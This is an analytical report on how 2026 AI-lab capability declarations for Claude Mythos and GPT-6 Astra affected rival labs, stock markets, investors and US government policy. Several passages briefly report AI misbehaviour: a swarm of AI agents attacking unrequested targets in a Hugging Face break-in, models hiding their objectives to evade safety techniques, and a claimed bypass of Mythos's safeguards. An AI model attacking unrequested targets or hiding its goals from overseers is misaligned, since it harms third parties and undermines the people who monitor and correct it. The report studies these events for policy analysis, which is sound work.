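OpenAI also expanded its trusted-access program for cybersecurity shortly after the Mythos announcement. Such programs give vetted defenders access to abilities that a company's filters block for the general public. The expansion resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but Ding notes that OpenAI's program had been running since February. OpenAI had already listed "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards in April 2025. In December, four months before Mythos, it was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity.

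Anthropic didn't give OpenAI the idea, though it may have affected when OpenAI expanded its program or by how much. If it did, OpenAI could have been reacting to Anthropic's product as much as to its warning. Anthropic was offering some of the world's largest software companies free use of a powerful security tool, and OpenAI wanted to work with the same kinds of organizations. An expanded program protects software and wins customers, so it's hard to classify as either a safety move or a product move.

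Over the following months, both companies competed openly for security work. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and introduced GPT-6 Cyber in early November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited an unnamed security company's finding that all the other frontier models it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. By then, seven months had passed since the original announcement, with several launches in between, and ordinary competition is enough to explain what both companies were doing.

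### After GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best case for separating the effect of an announcement from the effect of a product. OpenAI said on August 7 that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, but outside customers couldn't buy it until September 3. During those 27 days, rivals could react to the notice, the Hugging Face break-in or rumors about the launch, but not to sales lost to Astra.

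Anthropic's main product move in that period was releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to 凤凰网's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), Anthropic called it the strongest model for programming and knowledge work. Anthropic also cut the price of cache reads by 75%. Customers pay this price when they reuse text the model has already processed, such as a long document they ask several questions about.

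OpenAI announced its finding that Astra was Critical on the day Fable 5.1 was released, so the release can't have been a response to the finding. It could have been a response to the August notice 25 days earlier, which left enough time to change a price or move a launch date, though very little to build a model. A price cut is an odd response to news about hacking ability, but it makes more sense if Anthropic expected Astra to compete for its customers.

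Reuters then reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering another new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the launch of Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment. Chinese coverage, including 潘's *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额* (2026), described this as a possible early release, but Reuters didn't say that Anthropic might bring a launch forward, so its story doesn't establish a case of pursuit. Reuters also said that Anthropic was assessing the model's safety as part of the decision.

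Three sets of usage figures explain the concern:

- Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, and Claude Fable for about 8%.
- On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.
- OpenRouter also compares how much text the two companies' models process. Anthropic had more than half of the combined total from January to June, but only about 35% in the first week of September.

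凤凰网 and 潘 attribute the 13% and 8% figures to OpenRouter, but The Straits Times attributes them to Ramp. The figures compare two models, Astra and Fable, rather than their developers. Fable's share had stalled at around 11% before Astra came out because many businesses preferred the cheaper Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic's total share was higher than 8%. Astra was on sale for only part of the first week of September, so it probably wasn't the only reason for OpenAI's 65% share of the text.

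Astra itself probably explains the figures better than the declaration of its Critical rating. Customers could not spend money on Astra until it went on sale, and Reuters's sources referred to its launch, not its risk tier. The rating may have made some customers curious, but the usage data can't distinguish that curiosity from interest in a better model.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Forlini calls Anthropic's answer to Astra, followed on November 9. They cost $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. Cached text cost 20 cents per million tokens, compared with a dollar for Astra. Anthropic competed on price and programming ability. It kept filters that blocked high-risk hacking tasks and, at least in public, didn't try to win customers back by weakening its safeguards.

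### The Navier–Stokes effort

The best-documented case of a developer trying to catch up involved a mathematics problem, not a safety declaration. Ding cites OpenAI's own account that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. The problem is to settle whether solutions to the equations that describe fluid flow can break down, and it carries a million-dollar prize.

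OpenAI published a solution on September 8, 2026. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work but says news of someone else's progress led it to start working on the problem.

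The episode shows how quickly an AI company can respond when it already has the models and only needs to apply them to a new problem. Catching up with Mythos or Astra would take much longer, because a rival would have to train a better model. The rumor also contained no warning of a hazard. In Ding's model, a confirmed hazard gives the rival a reason to hold back, but nobody expected a proof about fluids to cause an accident. The episode is therefore good evidence that news of progress can prompt rivals to try to catch up, but weak evidence that a safety declaration would.

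Anthropic later advertised its own models' work in mathematics. When it released Fable 5.2, it said that 1,000 agents had taken 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, compared with 11 days for an earlier research model. Forlini connects this emphasis on mathematics to the headlines OpenAI had been getting.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

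A declaration can also affect rivals through their own safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules that make their obligations depend partly on what other developers have.

OpenAI's clause covers a developer that creates or releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only on these conditions:

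- "doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- OpenAI tells the public about the change
- "we keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer"

OpenAI must also share information to support the last claim. The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what already exists. If a competitor sells an unfiltered model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies, attackers will use it. OpenAI's filters then prevent less harm, so loosening them adds less risk than before.

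OpenAI can't use this clause as an excuse when a rival declares that its model has crossed a threshold and applies matching safeguards. The clause is about careless developers, who may be the least likely to declare anything. Neither of OpenAI's August notices about Astra mentions an adjustment under the clause, and both describe stricter safeguards. Competitors' models can also matter in routine decisions, because "the baseline risk from other deployments" is one of four things OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

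Anthropic's July 2026 policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
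| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", without necessarily delaying |

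"Highly capable" here means past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first version of these commitments, from February 2026, defined that threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Skill at hacking or biology doesn't count, so OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra had no direct effect on the first two commitments.

OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement covers models that can fully automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic had such a model and was delaying its release because it believed it was well ahead. If OpenAI then declared a model Critical in self-improvement, or even said it couldn't rule this out, Anthropic would no longer have clear evidence that its competitors were far behind, and its promise to delay would lapse. The second commitment would replace it only if every competitor with such a model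 was careful, so a single reckless company would leave Anthropic without a binding reason to wait.

Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when AI is creating high risks across the industry, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

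The third commitment works in the opposite direction. Developers often describe new safeguards in detail when they make a declaration, as OpenAI did with its monitoring system. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to match any that were clearly better than its own and no more expensive to add.

### Whether declarations spread safeguards or slowed work

The Astra declaration slowed OpenAI's own work, though the company had already begun slowing down. In its August 18 notice, OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. Immediately after the incident, it paused frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Because of the August 7 conclusion about Astra, it then added monitoring and stricter security rules, which delayed work with that model.

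It's harder to find a competitor that slowed down because of the declaration. Some support for slower progress also predated it. Employees of frontier AI companies had been signing a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By July 28, ten days before OpenAI's first notice about Astra, it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026).

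On September 12, nine days after Astra's release, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. He argues that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He doesn't cite Astra's Critical rating as a reason. He urges every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

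Altman and Elon Musk supported the essay. A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing its new model, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) suggested that Anthropic might accept a slowdown only while it was in the lead. Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, so a release wouldn't have broken a promise, but it would have shown how hard it is for one company to slow down while customers are moving to a competitor.

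One proposal from the essay did spread. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and that access began in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four outside groups. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also made "pacing the frontier" one of three policy goals and promised detailed proposals soon. Safety ideas can therefore spread between rivals within about two months, but these spread through an essay and a shared fear of another incident rather than a threshold declaration.

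In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

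Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that running both races is worthwhile. A declaration like the one about Astra has the same problem, because rivals see better safeguards and a more capable model at the same time.

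In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

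## How investors responded

News about Claude Mythos moved the shares of cybersecurity companies by several percent in March and April 2026. There is much less evidence that investors used any declaration to judge which AI developer was ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded at the time, so most of the evidence comes from other companies' share prices.

### How to detect a reaction

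Economists usually test for such a reaction with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then compare its actual return in a short window around the news with the return they would have expected. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. On March 27, 2026, after news of Mythos leaked, Palo Alto Networks fell about 6% and the S&P 500 about 1%, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*. If Palo Alto's β were 1.2 and its α zero (both invented numbers), the market would account for a fall of about 1.2%, and the abnormal return would be about −4.8%.

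The method fails if other important news comes out in the same window. A longer window catches slow reactions but also includes more unrelated news. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price movements after the releases of two Chinese models, R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Prices moved almost immediately after K3's release, but after R1's release on January 20, 2025, they moved mainly between January 24 and 27. Both windows fell during earnings season, and K3's also overlapped with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore doesn't treat the price changes as effects of the releases.

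Share prices are also noisy. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 29 model releases by leading developers, comparing companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly with those whose shares tend to fall. Five trading days after a release, the first group was ahead by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or 0.9 after adjusting for other common influences on returns. Their statistics imply that this gap varied by about 2.8 points between releases, so a single release would need a gap of more than five points to stand out clearly.

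### Which announcements allow a test

Most declarations came too close to a product launch for an event study to separate their effects. This section also covers the Mythos leak, which wasn't a declaration, because its effect on share prices is better documented.

| Announcement | New product within two days? | Other news nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 22, 2025 | Yes, the same day | Release of Sonnet 4 |
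| OpenAI's biology notice, June 18, 2025 | No | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 17, 2025 | Yes, the same day | – |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity notice, December 10, 2025 | Yes, an update to GPT-5 the next day | – |
| Mythos leak, March 27, 2026 | No | A fall in the whole market |
| Mythos announcement, April 7, 2026 | Restricted access only | Free use for selected companies |
| Astra "cannot rule out" notice, August 7, 2026 | No | Astra's mathematics results, five days earlier |
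| Astra finding, September 1, 2026 | Yes, two days later | Claude Fable 5.1 and security companies' earnings |

It's unknown whether investors reacted to the biology declarations of 2025. Borri and colleagues studied 29 releases, including Claude 4 and GPT-5 but not ChatGPT agent, and report only the average reaction across all of them. Even a separate result for Claude 4 would combine the reaction to the ASL-3 declaration with the reaction to the release of two new Anthropic models.

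OpenAI's June notice avoided that problem but contained no test results. It's also hard to say which listed companies should gain or lose when a model gets better at biology. Contrary Research, which writes about technology companies for investors, mentions Claude 4's ASL-3 classification as a sign of the growing need for responsible development and doesn't use it to argue that Anthropic was ahead.

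### Security companies and Claude Mythos

Security shares had already fallen sharply when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that finds flaws in software and suggests fixes, on Friday, February 20, 2026. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reports a second day of losses on the Monday. Anthropic was selling a product that might compete with those of the security companies, but it hadn't said that it had a model too dangerous to release.

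Cybersecurity stocks next fell on March 27, after the Mythos leak. The iShares Cybersecurity ETF, which tracks the sector, lost 4.5%, according to Nath (2026), in *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*. In ShareCompare's (2026) figures from late that morning in New York, Tenable had fallen furthest. The third fall was on April 9, two days after the official announcement. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* calls this fall surprising because so many of the industry's top companies were working with Anthropic on the project.

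| Company | February 23 | March 27 | April 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Nearly −10% | About −6% | −7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −3% | About −6% | −3.9% |
| Zscaler | Nearly −10% | About −6% | −11.4% |
| Okta | More than −6% | About −7% | – |
| Tenable | −12% | −8.3% (morning) | – |
| Netskope | −12% | −6.3% (morning) | – |
| SentinelOne | More than −4% | – | −5.4% |

These are raw returns, and some have other explanations. CRN cites a report that analysts disagreed about whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler. Part of Palo Alto's February loss followed weak quarterly results, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. General software companies also fell in February, with Atlassian, Datadog, Intuit and Workday losing 4.6% to 10% over the week.

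Investors seem to have worried that AI would replace security companies' products, although a warning about more dangerous hackers might be expected to increase demand for them. ThreatCluster attributes the March fall to fears that a model able to detect and respond to threats automatically would turn security into a cheap commodity.

Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. The investment bank Berenberg, quoted by ShareCompare, expected only incremental advances and said the reported abilities were "not new in principle", since Claude could already help developers find and fix flaws. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* that Stephens, another investment bank, thought a model like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security.

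By about June, investors had moved toward Stephens's view. *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* describes the model as a "much-needed lifeline" for security companies, whose shares had rallied. It also reports that CrowdStrike's shares then fell 8% and Palo Alto's 3% in a week when both companies reported earnings. Joseph Gallo, an analyst at Jefferies, said people had probably got "a little over their skis", because the benefits of AI would take years to arrive.

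The same model was therefore bad news for security shares in the spring and good news by the summer. Both times, investors must have thought that AI was becoming good at finding or exploiting flaws, or expected other investors to think so. But they didn't need a view on which developer was ahead. A company that replaces its security software with AI could buy the AI from OpenAI as easily as from Anthropic, and attackers could use either company's models.

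For most of the companies in the table, the February losses were at least as large as those in March, even though Claude Code Security was an ordinary product. This is another reason not to attribute the March losses to the warning itself. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of 31 companies, found that trading around other Anthropic news on February 24 rose to about twice its normal level among older service companies. Trading rose almost as much in a comparison group of software and infrastructure companies, but only some of this attention led to large price falls. Investors were apparently judging how AI would affect each kind of business.

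### Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI's August 7 notice is the easiest case for isolating how investors and rivals responded to the announcement itself, because there was no product yet. But investors already had reason to think the model, Astra, was strong. The previous Sunday, OpenAI had published Astra's proofs of ten long-standing mathematics problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026).

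August 7 was also a Friday. If OpenAI published the notice after the stock market closed, the first reaction would have come on Monday, August 10, along with any reaction to other weekend news. SiliconANGLE's Friday evening article covers the safeguards and the definition of Critical but gives no share prices, and Taboga's latest price comparison is from July. It is therefore still unclear whether shares in security companies, Microsoft or OpenAI's other listed backers moved unusually after the notice.

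The September 1 finding is a much worse test of investors' response because other news around that time could also have moved share prices. On August 28, ThreatCluster's *AI Threats Drive Surge in Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had risen 20% and Okta 29% after both beat expectations and raised their forecasts. The companies attributed their growth to more frequent AI-related attacks. Fable 5.1 and Astra launched in the same week as the finding. A window covering both the August notice and the September finding would also include OpenAI's disclosure that it had paused training.

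Even if no other news affected Microsoft's share price around the announcement, the price would be a poor measure of whether investors thought OpenAI was ahead. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listed company worth $3 trillion owns a $200 billion stake in an AI developer. If an announcement made the developer 5% more valuable, the stake would gain $10 billion, about 0.3% of the listed company's value. Ordinary daily price changes would hide a gain that small.

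A more direct test would use futures contracts whose prices depend on what traders expect the developers to be worth. Taboga found such contracts for Anthropic and OpenAI on cryptocurrency exchanges in July. If traders had taken the August notice as evidence that OpenAI was ahead, the price of OpenAI's contract should have risen relative to Anthropic's. These exchanges are also open at weekends, which would help with an announcement on a Friday. But Taboga warns that few people trade these contracts, so their prices may not be very informative.

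The market reaction to the release of Kimi K3 suggests that investors saw it as a threat to its closest competitors, although other news that week may also have affected prices. Between July 15 and 17, shares in the Chinese AI developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Zhipu had the highest-scoring model with downloadable weights before K3 came out. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI but have many other businesses, fell only about 1%. The contracts for Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0%. The fall in security shares after the Mythos news can't show how investors judged the effect on competing AI developers.

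### Valuations and fundraising

Private investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI much more highly after 2025, but rapid revenue growth can explain much of the increase. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists the main funding rounds. The last column here divides each valuation by reported annualized revenue.

| Funding round | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
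|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $300 billion | Not announced | – |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | At most 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | About $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | At most 21 |

Anthropic announced Mythos between its February and May funding rounds. From one round to the next, its valuation rose about 2.5 times and its revenue about 3.4 times, so investors paid less per dollar of revenue after the announcement than before it. They might have paid more if they had seen Mythos as proof of a lasting lead. This isn't conclusive, because the ratio of valuation to revenue often falls as a company grows, and it might have fallen further without Mythos.

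Much of the revenue growth also came before the announcement could have affected sales. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion by April 10, after rising 58% in March alone. Nolan described Anthropic as "ahead on capability" and thought that holding Mythos back could benefit the company in the long run. Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the controlled rollout "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Those officers are potential customers, so a safety restriction could raise a company's value even if it didn't persuade investors that its model is the best.

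The dates of funding rounds are only a rough guide to what investors knew. SoftBank agreed on February 27 to the price behind OpenAI's March valuation, about a month before OpenAI announced the full round. When Astra went on sale in September, Stan still put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. By October, the company was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Peterson. The deal wasn't final, and it followed Astra's first month of sales as well as the Critical rating.

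Investors' statements offer little support for the charge that companies time declarations to help them raise money. Peterson examined these statements and funding announcements and found that they emphasized businesses adopting AI and using agents for complex work. But Peterson was studying how the companies could earn enough to justify their valuations, and might have left out a passing reference to a safety threshold. Investors may also have had reasons for investing that they didn't publish.

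Traders also responded to ordinary financial results. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz (2026) considered disappointing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic fell only about 4% on prediction markets. Mowshowitz attributed the small drop to people already knowing that its models had lost ground, partly because Astra was impressive. If so, traders cared about how good Astra was in practice, and the Critical rating may not have mattered to them.

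### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On the cover, the company presents its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other shareholder votes, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the voting power. Ordinary shareholders will therefore find it hard to overrule a decision to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

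Some analysts had expected this structure to hurt the share price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public benefit status. Before the prospectus came out, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the details could move the score as low as 5.5 or as high as 8.5. Its open questions included whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its role, and both turned out to be the case.

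About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that insurers might not be able to cover the damage from a major AI accident. It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Such a decline could lead to more precautionary declarations.

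These warnings are poor evidence of a lead. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a company in second place would have the same reason. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a training delay, which was a small exception.

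The filing also describes a commercial reason to keep going. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. An investor who accepts that plan would have reason to see a long safety delay as harmful to the company, even if a reputation for caution helps Anthropic win customers.

Demand for the shares was strong despite the warnings. Anthropic sold them at $83 each, and they rose 17% on November 19, their first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Economists can now use Anthropic's own share price to measure how investors react to its declarations.

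## How governments responded

Most officials who reacted to these announcements treated the models as dangerous. Fewer saw evidence that the United States was ahead in AI, and they rarely said which American company was leading. The strongest reactions were to Claude Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | What officials said or did | Treated the capability as dangerous? | View on who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
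| April 7 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs about Mythos | Yes | None |
| Mid-April | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Mythos a "step function change" | Not in that remark | The United States, because of Mythos |
| June 2 | President Trump signed an order on testing powerful models | Yes | The United States, because of talent and light regulation |
| June 12 | Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes | Perhaps implied an American lead |
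| July 24 | Qiushi's website commented on the Hugging Face break-in | Yes | None |
| August | Chinese officials reportedly worried about Mythos as a weapon | Yes | Perhaps implied an American lead |
| November 16 | Qiushi warned of a threat to human survival | Yes | A few developed countries, by number of models |

Governments seem to have said little in official statements about the biology declarations of 2025. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, four months after Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers list biological attacks among the possible dangers of advanced AI. They also claim that California is "leading the world" in AI, which they credit to its companies and universities. They cite no declaration or particular model for either claim.

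### Mythos and the banks

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted banks to know about the risks from Mythos and "potential similar models", and to take precautions. They evidently thought other developers might also come to have such a model. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis, puts the number of banks at five, each important enough that its failure could threaten the financial system.

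The meeting was a little less dramatic than the headlines suggested, since many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that Bessent had used the occasion to discuss the cyber risks with them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

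The timing suggests the officials already knew about the model. Notice & Comment says Anthropic worked with the federal government on the restricted release. If so, the Treasury learned little from the public announcement, and the meeting is better evidence of how officials respond to a private briefing than of how they interpret an announcement.

Bessent warned banks about Anthropic's newest model five weeks after announcing that, on the president's orders, the Treasury would stop using the company's products. A week after the warning, he cited the model as a reason to expect America to stay ahead of China. He could treat the model as both dangerous and a sign of an American lead without thinking well of Anthropic.

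### An order about testing, and a lead

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, but he rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so because David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump treated the American lead in AI as a reason to regulate less, however dangerous the models were. He said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026)).

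Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he attributes America's lead to the talent of its AI industry and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. He names no company or model.

The order created a government threshold to go alongside those in the companies' own frameworks. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and the security of classified networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Companies can then volunteer to:

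- ask the government whether a model they are still developing is over the threshold
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Trump also told officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with the industry to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs.

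Outsiders learn much less from this threshold than from a public declaration. The test is classified and the order doesn't require anyone to announce a result, so rivals may never find out that a model has crossed the threshold. But the government no longer has to rely on a developer's own account of its model, at least if the developer takes part.

### The export controls of June 2026

The order bars reading its testing scheme as a compulsory licensing system for new models. But ten days later, the administration used export law to impose a license requirement on two of Anthropic's models. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a license to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own foreign employees (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The company cut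 off all its customers to be sure of complying, and called the requirement a misunderstanding.

An administration official gave Axios three reasons:

- Another company claimed to have found a way around Mythos's safeguards.
- The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic hadn't done so.
- The government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own national security systems.

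A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

By these accounts, the government was punishing Anthropic for weak safeguards and a refusal to wait, not for its candor in April. That counts against the theory that Anthropic suffered for warning officials about its own models. The theory isn't entirely wrong, though, because a report that someone had bypassed a model's filters would have caused less alarm if nobody had thought the model dangerous.

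The controls may also imply that the government believed America was ahead, since keeping a model from foreigners achieves little if they already have one as good. They don't imply that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had rated that model High in cybersecurity, the same as its previous flagships, so the request didn't depend on the model reaching a new risk tier.

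On June 26, Lutnick's department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". A spokesman said officials had worked to ensure that America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access this way (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Lutnick said that approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Two weeks earlier, officials had treated the same models as too dangerous for foreigners. Officials seem to have cited an American lead to justify both caution and release, so citing it isn't good evidence that they had learned anything new about who was ahead.

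In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

### The Pentagon's separate quarrel

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a month before the Mythos announcement, because the company wouldn't allow the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the government's position was that a private company's rules shouldn't constrain military policy.

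Mythos improved Anthropic's relations with parts of the government. Bove calls the June settlement a "reset of sorts", and another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that a four-month standoff was easing. But the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Courts have split over the label, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied to Anthropic under two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down its use under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld its use under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

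The majority in Washington took seriously Hegseth's worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. The Commerce Department had almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's safeguards were too easy to get around. Declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold could add to the Pentagon's worry, because the declaration usually comes with more filters and monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

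### Government testing of Astra

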